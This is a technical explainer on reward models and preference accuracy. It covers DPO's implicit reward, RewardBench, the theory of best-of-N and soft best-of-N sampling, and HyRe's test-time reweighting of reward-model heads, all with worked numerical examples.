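# Test-time reweighting with reward models and the preference accuracy of language models

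## Reward models, preference accuracy and direct preference optimisation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers of language models use reward models mostly during training. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

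A reward model can also be used after training. The language model generates several answers to the same question, and the reward model's scores are used to choose which one the user gets. Methods that work at this stage, called test time or inference time, don't change the language model's weights. The main alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Researchers usually compare the two approaches by preference accuracy, which is how often a scorer gives the higher score to the response labelled as better in a pair.

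### From one pair to a training loss

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built a set of 419 hand-checked comparisons called LLMBar. One prompt is a question about what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The first response is one short sentence stating that there was an independence referendum. The second is a long, fluent paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement, but it omits what happened that day. The label marks the short answer as better. A prompt with two responses and such a label is called a preference pair. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

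If a reward model scores the short answer 1.2 and the long one 0.4 (invented numbers), it has ranked the pair correctly. If it scores the long one 2.0 instead, the ranking is wrong. This mistake is easy to make because detail and polish usually go with good answers.

Some preference labels are less reliable than others. Zeng and colleagues discarded a comparison in which the prompt asked for any yes-or-no question and the annotator had preferred one about lunch to one about a meeting. Human annotators agreed with each other only 66% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench, two earlier collections, compared with 94% for experts on LLMBar. When people disagree that often, even an excellent scorer cannot match their labels much better than they match each other's.

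To learn from pairs, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. In the form that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B on prompt x is

P(A beats B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

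Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts a 69% chance that a judge picks the short answer. Equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. Under this rule, each response has a fixed hidden strength, and each human choice is a noisy measurement of it. This is a simplification, but Lambert considers it useful.

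An explicit reward model is usually a language model with a different ending. In place of the layer that predicts the next word, the developer attaches a small linear layer, called a head, that turns the network's final internal state into one number. Training then minimises, over many pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the label. In the Catalonia example, the loss is 0.37 when the short answer leads by 0.8 and 1.17 when it trails by 0.8. The loss is about 4.0 when the short answer trails by 4 and 0.02 when it leads by 4. Training therefore adjusts the model most for pairs that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin, and very little for pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

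Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer puts the chosen response above the rejected one, with a tie counting as half. A scorer that gives every response the same number therefore gets 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy does not depend on the margin, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 4. Two reward models with the same accuracy can have quite different scores, and this matters when someone uses the scores themselves, not only their order, to choose between answers.

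### Why DPO needs no separate reward model

Classic RLHF has two stages. The developer first fits a reward model to the pairs, then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty of strength β (beta) for departing from the reference model. The reference model, written π_ref, is the language model before preference training. Ideally, the second stage produces a model whose probabilities are the reference model's, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to one.

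Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran that formula backwards. Given a trained model π, one can solve for the reward function under which π would be the ideal result:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The term Z(x) is the rescaling constant. It is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the two responses in a pair share their prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model looks only at the difference between two scores, Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's training loss gives the DPO loss:

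loss = −log σ( β log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

This is the same loss as before, with the language model's log-ratios in place of the reward scores. Fitting the preferences therefore trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The quantity β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which compares the language model's probabilities with the reference model's, is the implicit reward.

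Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight the more strongly the implicit reward favours the rejected response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

In principle, scoring this way does not limit what the model can learn. The same paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt, since such a term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal language model. This result concerns what the formula can express, so it does not settle whether a DPO-trained model and an explicit reward model, fitted to the same finite data, will rank new pairs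 equally well.

Scoring answers with a DPO-trained model requires comparing its log-probabilities with the reference model's. If the reference model gives the short Catalonia answer a log-probability of −12 and the long one −150, and training moves these to −10 and −153, the log-ratios are +2 and −3. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the model ranks the pair correctly and predicts a 62% chance that a judge would agree. β does not affect accuracy, because multiplying both scores by the same positive number cannot change their order. The raw log-probabilities would have been a poor guide because every extra word multiplies in another probability below one, which makes long texts improbable whatever their merit. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of that effect.

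*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that the division matters. It compares fourteen DPO-trained models scored with and without their reference models. Without them, average accuracy fell for every model, by between 4.5 and 18 points. Using a similar but wrong reference model lowered accuracy further, to around the level of guessing. So although DPO spares the developer from training a separate reward model, anyone who wants to use the implicit reward needs both the trained model and the exact one it started from. Some developers release the trained model without saying clearly which model it started from, which makes published scores for those models harder to trust.

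### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues introduced RewardBench, the benchmark that supplies much of the published evidence on preference accuracy. It consists of preference pairs in four categories, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
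| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often polished, but subtly off the instruction or somewhat worse |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one | Helps with the harmful request, or refuses the harmless one |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution |

Each category consists of smaller subsets. In Safety, the XSTest Should Respond subset has 250 pairs whose prompts contain an alarming word but ask for nothing dangerous. One prompt asks how best to describe an assassination in a book the user is writing, and the chosen response gives advice on setting the scene and building tension. The rejected response is always a full or partial refusal from one of several language models, or a stock apology if none of them refused. In the neighbouring subsets the right answer is to refuse, so a scorer that simply favours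 caution or compliance will fail on one or the other.

Chat Hard takes all but 37 of its pairs from LLMBar, and the largest subset is LLMBar Neighbor, with 134 pairs. To make one, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and looked up a similar but not identical one in the same dataset. A weak model answered the real instruction, while the rejected response was a better-written answer to the neighbour. One such instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. The neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. The chosen response is the bare number 96, and the rejected response is a tidy explanation ending in the formula 6s². (The weak model had in fact answered 144, and the researchers corrected it by hand.)

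They then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. This filter was designed to keep pairs that mislead a fairly capable judge. Scores below 50% on these subsets are therefore quite possible, and they don't necessarily mean that the scorer does worse than chance on ordinary questions.

Scoring follows the definition of preference accuracy closely, except that a win requires a strictly higher score for the chosen response. Lambert and colleagues tried to prevent reward models from using length to identify the chosen response, by designing the set so that chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. Within most categories, every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, they give the 447 mathematics pairs more weight so that mathematics and code count equally.

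The overall score is calculated in two ways, so figures from different tables may not be comparable. The 2024 paper averages the four categories with a fifth group of older preference datasets, which is given half weight, while other tables use only the four categories. For Tülu 2 DPO 70B, a DPO-trained model, the four category scores in the paper average 79.0, but including the older datasets lowers the overall score to 76.1. This difference of about three points is as large as many of the improvements that later papers report.

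RewardBench is now old, and the best reward models have little room left to improve on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor, appeared in June 2025. It compares one chosen response with three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of its prompts come from real, previously unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. On average, models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

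Part of that drop is expected because the scorer must beat three rejected responses instead of one. A scorer that beats any single rejected response 95% of the time would beat all three only about 86% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The rest of the drop presumably reflects harder material and some overfitting to the first benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks correlate less strongly for outside models than for those Malik and colleagues trained, which they interpret as a sign that developers may have been tuning to the original.

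### Reweighting responses and reweighting heads

"Reweighting" at test time can refer to two different operations. The first, response reweighting, changes the chance that each candidate answer reaches the user. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates several answers, say ten, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest scorer. A softer version picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. Response reweighting doesn't change the reward model or require new labels, but the language model has to generate all ten answers to show one.

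Head reweighting changes the reward model that scores the answers. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model 100 heads instead of one, all on the same shared network. The extra heads add only 0.03% to the size of a 2-billion-parameter network. All the heads learn from the same training pairs, but they disagree on cases that the training data leave open. A few labelled pairs from a particular user or task, called adaptation examples, then show which heads are more reliable for that user or task, and those heads get more weight in the final score. This requires labels but no extra answers from the language model.

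A made-up example with two heads shows the effect. On the Catalonia pair, the first head scores the short answer 1.5 and the long one 0.5. The second head favours detail and scores them 0.2 and 1.6. With equal weights, the averages are 0.85 and 1.05, so the reward model ranks the pair wrongly for a user who wants direct answers. If a few examples from that user shift the weights to 70% and 30%, the scores become 1.11 and 0.83, and the model ranks the pair correctly without any change to the parameters of the network or the heads.

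Response reweighting could not have fixed that pair, because it takes the reward model's scores as given. It can change which answers people see, but not how accurately the reward model ranks two given texts. A system can combine it with head adjustment by first adjusting the heads to a user and then using the adjusted scores to choose among new answers. DPO differs from both methods because it trains preferences into the language model's weights, so serving a user with different preferences requires more training or an additional method.

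Researchers measure two kinds of outcome. One is accuracy on fixed pairs of existing texts, such as those in RewardBench. The other is the quality of a whole system's answers, usually reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the system's answer to a competitor's. Lee and colleagues report both accuracy on several sets of pairs and a win rate for summaries picked by the reweighted model.

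A scorer that does well on the first kind of test may not do well on the second. It may always tell a working program from a broken one and still be no help in choosing among ten that all work. When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, they listed how performance on it relates to results after training as an open question.

A DPO-trained model's preference accuracy depends on the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's, but the answers it generates depend only on its own probabilities. For example, if a response's log-probability rises from −60 to −40 during training, its implicit reward is 2.0 when β is 0.1. That is enough to rank it above most alternatives in a fixed pair, but the model will still almost never generate that response.

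## What theory says about reweighting responses by reward

Always returning the response with the highest reward score is risky, because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. Optimising only for the score can also reduce a system's output to a few stock answers. Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons for penalising a language model for moving away from the reference model. Reweighting responses at test time aims for the same compromise between reward and closeness to the reference model.

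Suppose a language model can write only three responses to a prompt: weak, fair and good. The reference model writes them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A reward model, assumed for now to be exactly right, gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model's expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

### The tilted distribution

The usual measure of how far a distribution π has moved from the reference model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

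KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The sum is over all possible responses y to the prompt x, and the logarithm is natural. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A system that always returned the good response would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 from the reference model.

The goal is to find the distribution that maximises

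expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With β at 1, the reference model itself achieves 0.5, since its KL divergence from itself is zero. Always returning the good response achieves 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, which is worse than changing nothing. The best distribution is somewhere in between. It is the tilted distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The rescaling constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all responses. To see why this distribution is the best, solve the formula for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO. The result is β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward in the goal makes the reference model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

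β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π, so the only way to raise this value is to reduce the KL divergence between π and π*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted distribution π* is the unique optimum.

In the example with β at 1, tilting multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, giving 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives tilted probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The expected reward rises to 1.06 at a KL divergence of 0.30. Expected reward minus KL divergence is therefore about 0.77, compared with 0.5 for the reference model.

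The most likely response is now the fair one, although the good one has the highest reward. This happens even when the optimisation succeeds, because the good response started out three times less likely than the fair one, and at this β a reward lead of 1 multiplies its relative probability by only 2.72. In general, a response that starts out less likely than another overtakes it in the tilted distribution only if its reward lead exceeds β times the log of the factor by which it was less likely. Here, the good response overtakes the fair one only if β is below 1/log 3, or about 0.91. With β at 0.5, the tilted probabilities are about 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, in the same order as the rewards.

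Several papers write β for what is 1/β here, so in those papers a larger β puts more weight on the reward, not less.

### Why DPO has the same optimum

DPO's implicit reward is the expression for the reward in this derivation without the term β log Z(x). In the example, the implicit rewards of the tilted distribution are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23 at β = 1, and −1.06, −0.06 and 0.94 at β = 0.5. Both sets are the true rewards shifted by a constant, so they rank the responses correctly and keep the gaps of 1 between them. This holds at β = 1 even though the tilted distribution gives the fair response a higher probability than the good one.

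DPO training would produce this distribution given unlimited labels and a perfect optimiser. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards, the good response beats the fair one in 73% of comparisons and the weak one in 88%, and the fair response beats the weak one in 73%. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's predictions match these percentages, which requires neighbouring implicit rewards to differ by 1. With β at 1, the fair response must be 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 times as likely as the weak one, and the good response 0.91 times as likely as the fair one. Only the tilted distribution has these ratios.

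Rafailov and colleagues proved this uniqueness in general, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. The argument depends on labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons that link all the possible responses, and training that finds the lowest possible loss. Real DPO runs don't fully meet any of these conditions, so how accurately DPO-trained models rank responses has to be measured.

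Under ideal conditions, DPO training and test-time reweighting with the same reward and the same β produce the same distribution. The choice between them then depends on whether it takes fewer resources to generate extra candidates for every query or to retrain the language model whenever the reward model or β changes.

### Best-of-N sampling

Computing Z(x) is impractical for a real language model, so test-time methods use a sample of responses instead. Best-of-N draws N responses independently from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward score. Let p(y) be the probability that a single draw is y, and let F(y) be the probability that it scores no higher than y. If no two responses have the same reward, best-of-N returns y with probability F(y)^N − (F(y) − p(y))^N. The first term is the probability that all N draws score no higher than y, and the second is the probability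 that they all score lower.

For the weak, fair and good responses, F is 0.6, 0.9 and 1. With two draws, the squares are 0.36, 0.81 and 1, so best-of-2 returns the three responses with probabilities 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19. The expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.83, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.12.

For years, papers calculated this KL divergence as log N − (N−1)/N, which gives 0.19 for N = 2. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, where a model has two equally likely outputs and one is better than the other, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the three-response example, the true value for N = 100 is 2.30 and the formula gives 3.62.

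The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely response. A particular long essay has a tiny probability, so the formula works well for long texts, but it can be badly wrong for short answers such as "yes" or a single number. They also proved that best-of-N beats a single draw from the reference model at most N/(N+1) of the time, or two thirds for N = 2. In the example, it wins 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

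Best-of-N can come close to a tilted distribution, though it does not in general produce one. In the example, the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence as best-of-2 has a β of about 1.53 and an expected reward of 0.85, the highest possible at that divergence. Best-of-2 has an expected reward of 0.83, which is only slightly lower.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out when the match is exact. For a single output with no tied rewards, the rewards of the reference model's responses must have a maximum, and their shortfall from it must be exponentially distributed with mean β(N−1). This requires a continuous range of outputs, so a language model, which chooses from a finite vocabulary, can only approximate it.

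As outputs get longer, the KL divergence per token between best-of-N and the tilted distribution goes to zero, provided that each token depends only on a limited stretch of preceding text and the total reward is a sum of local rewards. An earlier result required every token to be independent of the others, so this one is closer to actual language. However, N must grow exponentially with length. If the permitted divergence is 0.1 per token, a 500-token response needs e^50 candidates, or about 5 × 10^21. The theorem shows that the two methods have the same limit, but it doesn't guarantee that they are close for best-of-10 on a one-page answer.

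A simpler model suggests why long responses are hard to improve by choosing among complete drafts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) considers texts whose tokens are independent and whose reward is the average of token rewards between 0 and 1. The longer the text, the closer this average stays to its usual value, so the candidates have similar scores. By the paper's calculation, raising the average reward by 0.1 on a 500-token text takes roughly 22,000 candidates. Choosing token by token avoids this exponential growth in candidates, but it requires a reward score at every token. Real text is not a string of independent tokens, as the paper acknowledges, and the estimate is probably too pessimistic when some drafts of an answer are right and others are plainly wrong.

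### Soft best-of-N as importance resampling

Best-of-N has only one control, the number of candidates, and raising it pushes the system towards the highest-scoring response regardless of the KL divergence from the reference model. Soft best-of-N adds a second control, β. It draws and scores candidates in the same way but then samples one with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). For example, if two candidates have rewards of 1 and 2 and β is 1, their weights are 2.72 and 7.39, so the system returns the better response 73% of the time. As β approaches zero, the method approaches best-of-N. When β is very large, all candidates are about equally likely, which amounts to sampling once from the reference model.

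The weights come from importance resampling, an old statistical technique that uses draws from one distribution to approximate draws from another. It weights each draw by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the source, then picks one draw with probability proportional to its weight. The target here is the tilted distribution and the source is the reference model, so the ratio is exp(reward/β)/Z(x). Z(x) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels when the weights are compared. The method therefore doesn't require computing Z(x) or the probability of any response.

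With only two draws and β at 1, soft best-of-N returns the weak, fair and good responses with probabilities of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. These are still far from the tilted distribution's 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, because 81% of the time neither draw is the good response.

| Distribution | Weak | Fair | Good | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
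| Soft best-of-2, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.24 |

Verdun and colleagues proved how quickly the gap closes as N grows. Their theorem assumes independent draws from the reference model, a finite set of possible responses and a fixed β above zero. Write P_N for the distribution that soft best-of-N produces. Then

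KL(π* ‖ P_N) ≤ log( 1 + CV²/N )

CV is the coefficient of variation of exp(reward/β), its standard deviation divided by its mean over responses from the reference model. The bound shrinks at least as fast as CV²/N. In the example with β = 1, CV² is 0.78, so the bound is 0.33 for two candidates and 0.075 for ten. The actual gap for two candidates is 0.13, well below the bound.

A second theorem bounds the shortfall in expected reward relative to the tilted distribution. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most M/(M + N), where N is the number of candidates and M is 1 less than the ratio of exp(1/β) to the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference model. With the example's rewards rescaled to that range, the bound is 55% for two candidates, where the actual shortfall is 35%, and 20% for ten.

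The number of candidates needed depends heavily on β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. With 100 candidates, any β of at least 0.62 guarantees a divergence of no more than 0.01. With β at 0.1, the same guarantee requires about 550,000 candidates. This is a worst-case figure, and many reward distributions will need far fewer. But a small β shifts probability towards responses that the reference model rarely writes, and weighting can favour these only if they appear among the candidates. In the example with β at 0.5, the tilted distribution returns the good response 66% of the time, and it takes at least 11 draws for that response to appear among the candidates with the same probability.

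The choice of β also limits how far soft best-of-N can move from the reference model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence that depends only on N, β and the range of the rewards. With β at 1 and rewards from 0 to 2, this bound approaches 2 as N grows, although the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of only 0.30. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves a much tighter bound: for any N, soft best-of-N is never further from the reference model than the tilted distribution is, even if the rewards have no upper limit. In this example, its divergence therefore never exceeds 0.30, while that of best-of-N approaches 2.30 as N grows.

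Phan and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence from the weights alone. They rescale the N weights to sum to one, subtract their entropy (a measure of how evenly the weight is spread) from log N, and average the result over many sets of candidates. This average is an upper bound on the divergence of soft best-of-N, and it exceeds the divergence of the tilted distribution by less than log 2. A developer can therefore check how far a given setting moves the system before deploying it.

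### Drawing candidates from several models

To save compute, a smaller model can draft the candidates for a large model's tilted distribution, provided that the weights correct for the difference between the two models. Each draft's weight is then exp(reward/β) multiplied by the large model's probability for it and divided by the small model's probability. This fails if the large model might write a response that the small model never would, because reweighting can't add a response that is missing from the drafts.

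*Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, October 2026) extends the method to several draft models. Together, the draft models must cover the large model's responses, but no single one has to cover them all. The paper recommends the balance heuristic, which weights each drafted response by exp(reward/β) times the large model's probability for it, divided by the average probability that the draft models give it.

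Suppose that one draft model writes the weak, fair and good responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another with 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Neither model covers all three responses, but together they do, with average probabilities of 0.55, 0.15 and 0.30. With β at 1, the weights are about 1.09, 5.44 and 2.46. The fair response gets a large weight because the drafts contain it less often than they should. Multiplying the weights by the average probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, as in the original calculation, so with many drafts the system approaches the tilted distribution.

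Rowan and Khisti proved a bound on the KL divergence from the tilted distribution for any valid weighting of this kind, and showed that the balance heuristic minimizes the bound when each model supplies equally many drafts. The bound goes to zero as N grows, but it contains a factor of exp(2R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. Their experiments used β = 0.05 in the notation used here. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that factor is e^40, and the bound is practically uninformative at the 3 to 192 drafts they tested.

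The experiments applied the method to one reasoning step at a time. Three 1.5-billion-parameter models wrote drafts for a target model, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. When the selected draft scored too low, the system used the target model instead. On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, three draft models with the balance heuristic solved 52% with 48 drafts per step, against 44% for a single draft model. With 192 drafts per step, the three models solved 44% and the single model 52%. With only 100 questions, differences of this size could easily be chance. Mixing draft models took 3% to 10% more time per step in the two largest settings. The results show that mixing is workable, but not that it gives more correct answers.

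### Which pairs reweighting can put right

In the example, the reference model is most likely to write the weak response and least likely to write the good one, so its probabilities order all three pairs wrongly. Ranking by reward orders all three correctly. The tilted distribution's probabilities order two pairs correctly at β = 1, where the fair response is still more likely than the good one, and all three at β = 0.5.

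Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. If its candidates are a fair response and a good one, it returns the good one every time, even if the reference model writes the fair one three times as often. Response reweighting replaces the language model's preferences among the candidates with the reward model's. Soft best-of-N also depends on the size of the score differences, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, even though it doesn't change preference accuracy.

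If the reward model swaps the scores of the fair and good responses, giving the fair one 2 and the good one 1, it still ranks two of the three pairs correctly. With β at 1, reweighting still raises the expected true reward from 0.50 under the reference model to 0.89. But the probability of the good response falls from 0.10 to 0.09, and at β = 0.5 it is 0.04. Drawing more candidates doesn't correct this, because as N grows, best-of-N converges on the fair response, which has a true reward of 1, instead of the good response, which has a true reward of 2.

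Aminian and colleagues give a general bound on this kind of loss, measured as the gap in expected true reward between soft best-of-N and always returning the truly best response. The bound has three parts. One disappears as N grows and another as β goes to zero. The third remains however many candidates the system draws. It is the typical size of the reward model's errors, multiplied by a factor that is larger when the reference model rarely writes the top responses. The bound is loose, because for the swapped scores, with unlimited candidates and β near zero, it allows a loss of about 5, although no loss in the example can exceed 2. An upper bound also can't prove that a loss must remain, but the swapped scores show that it can. With some reward models, drawing more candidates makes answers worse, which is called reward over-optimisation.

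A larger β reduces the effect of such ranking mistakes but doesn't correct the ranking. If the scores of a fair response and a good one are swapped, soft best-of-N with β = 1 still returns the good one 27% of the time, while best-of-N never does. Correcting the ranking requires a better reward model or new weights on the heads of the same one.

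## How a reward model can be reweighted from a few labelled examples

Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe) puts new weights on the heads of a reward model without retraining it. The first version of the paper, *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, came out in December 2024, and Lee and colleagues published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Each head is a hypothesis about how to rank answers when the training pairs don't determine the ranking. For example, if the better answers in a dataset are usually both longer and more accurate, the data don't show whether a short, accurate answer should rank above a long, slightly wrong one.

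### One hundred heads on one network

The large shared network, called the backbone, processes a prompt and response once and passes its final internal state to two small networks. Each has one hidden layer of 128 units and 100 outputs, one for each head. Training adjusts one of these networks and leaves the other, called the prior network, at its random starting parameters. A head's score is the sum of its outputs from the two networks. On a 2-billion-parameter backbone whose internal state has 2,048 numbers, the two small networks together have about 550,000 parameters.

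Training minimises the sum of the 100 heads' losses. Without the prior network, the heads would tend to converge on the same function. Suppose the fixed parts of two heads contribute +2 and −3 to the chosen response's lead on one training pair (all numbers here are invented). For both heads to give it a lead of 1, the trainable parts must learn to contribute −1 and +4. On an unfamiliar pair, the fixed parts might contribute −1 and +2, and the trainable parts +1.5 and −2.5. The totals are then +0.5 and −0.5, so the heads disagree on this pair although they agree on the training pair.

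This use of random priors comes from *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), which multiplies the random part by a scaling factor tuned roughly to each problem. Lee and colleagues set it to 100 in all their preference experiments. They also tested the idea on artificial data, in which simulated annotators labelled points in a square using conflicting straight-line boundaries. The heads' average matched the annotators' consensus. With a larger scaling factor, individual heads drew sharper boundaries, and the best-matching head agreed more closely with an annotator whose labels were not in the training data.

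The heads of a real reward model are not guaranteed to stay different. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses an ensemble of reward heads to decide which pairs to label, adds a term to the training loss to keep the heads from converging on one solution. Lee and colleagues found that terms that push heads apart often outweighed the training data and produced diverse but inaccurate heads.

### Setting the weights

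HyRe starts with equal weights on all the heads and then takes these steps:

1. Pick a pair from the target user or task and obtain its label.
2. Count how many of the pairs labelled so far each head ranks wrongly.
3. Give each head a weight proportional to exp(−errors), and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

The reweighted model scores a new response with the weighted sum of its heads' scores:

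r_w(x, y) = Σ_k w_k r_k(x, y), where w_k = exp(−E_k) / Σ_j exp(−E_j)

E_k is the number of errors that head k makes on the adaptation examples. Each additional error divides a head's weight by 2.72 relative to the others. The backbone processes each example only once, and the method adds less than 1% to time and memory. To serve another user, a developer only has to store another 100 weights.

Suppose a reward model has three heads, A, B and C, which make 0, 1 and 3 errors on five labelled pairs. The exponentials of the negative error counts are 1, 0.368 and 0.050, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. On a new pair, head A scores the user's preferred response 0.8 higher than the other, while B and C score it 1.0 and 0.4 lower.

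| Head | Errors | Weight | Lead of the preferred response | Weight × lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.705 | +0.8 | +0.564 |
| B | 1 | 0.259 | −1.0 | −0.259 |
| C | 3 | 0.035 | −0.4 | −0.014 |

The plain average of the leads is −0.2, so the uniform ensemble ranks the pair wrongly. A majority vote would also be wrong, by two heads to one. The weighted sum is +0.29, which ranks the pair correctly.

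The scale of a head's scores affects the weighted sum but not the head's weight, which is set by counting errors. If head B's scores were three times as large, its errors and weight would stay the same, but its lead of −3.0 would pull the weighted sum down to −0.23.

### The Bayesian justification

The formula for the weights has the same form as the tilted distribution. Heads replace responses, equal weights replace the reference model's probabilities, and each head's reward is minus its number of errors. The weights therefore minimise the expected number of errors plus the KL divergence from equal weights.

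*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) explains why this reweighting can count as updating beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies a prior belief by the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which requires a probability model of the data. The paper's version needs only a loss that measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data. It multiplies the prior belief by exp(−loss) and rescales the result. If the loss is the negative log of the data's probability under each hypothesis, this is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating.

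The argument assumes that losses on separate observations add up, that the new data is independent of the information that went into the prior, and that the result is the same whether the observations arrive together or one after another. Under these assumptions, Bissiri and colleagues show that the penalty for moving away from the prior must be the KL divergence, and the exponential formula follows.

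HyRe meets the last requirement. If head A gets a sixth pair wrong while B and C get it right, multiplying A's weight by 0.368 and rescaling gives weights of 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063 for A, B and C. Recomputing the weights from the total error counts of 1, 1 and 3 gives the same result.

Lee and colleagues describe their update as the unique coherent way to set ensemble weights from a loss function, but it is unique only once someone has chosen the loss and its scale. Bissiri and colleagues point out that multiplying a general loss by any positive number gives an equally coherent update, and they offer several ways to choose that number without recommending one. The theory therefore gives no reason why an error should cut a head's weight by a factor of 2.72 instead of 1.5 or 10.

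HyRe's factor of 2.72 corresponds to an assumption about how often labels are wrong. Suppose one head represents the user's preferences, but each label agrees with that head only with probability p, independently of the others. Bayes' rule then divides a head's weight by p/(1−p) for every error, which equals 2.72 when p is 0.73. So HyRe behaves like a Bayesian method that assumes even the right head will disagree with about a quarter of the labels. That rate seems reasonable for subjective preferences but too high for mathematics, where labels are more reliable.

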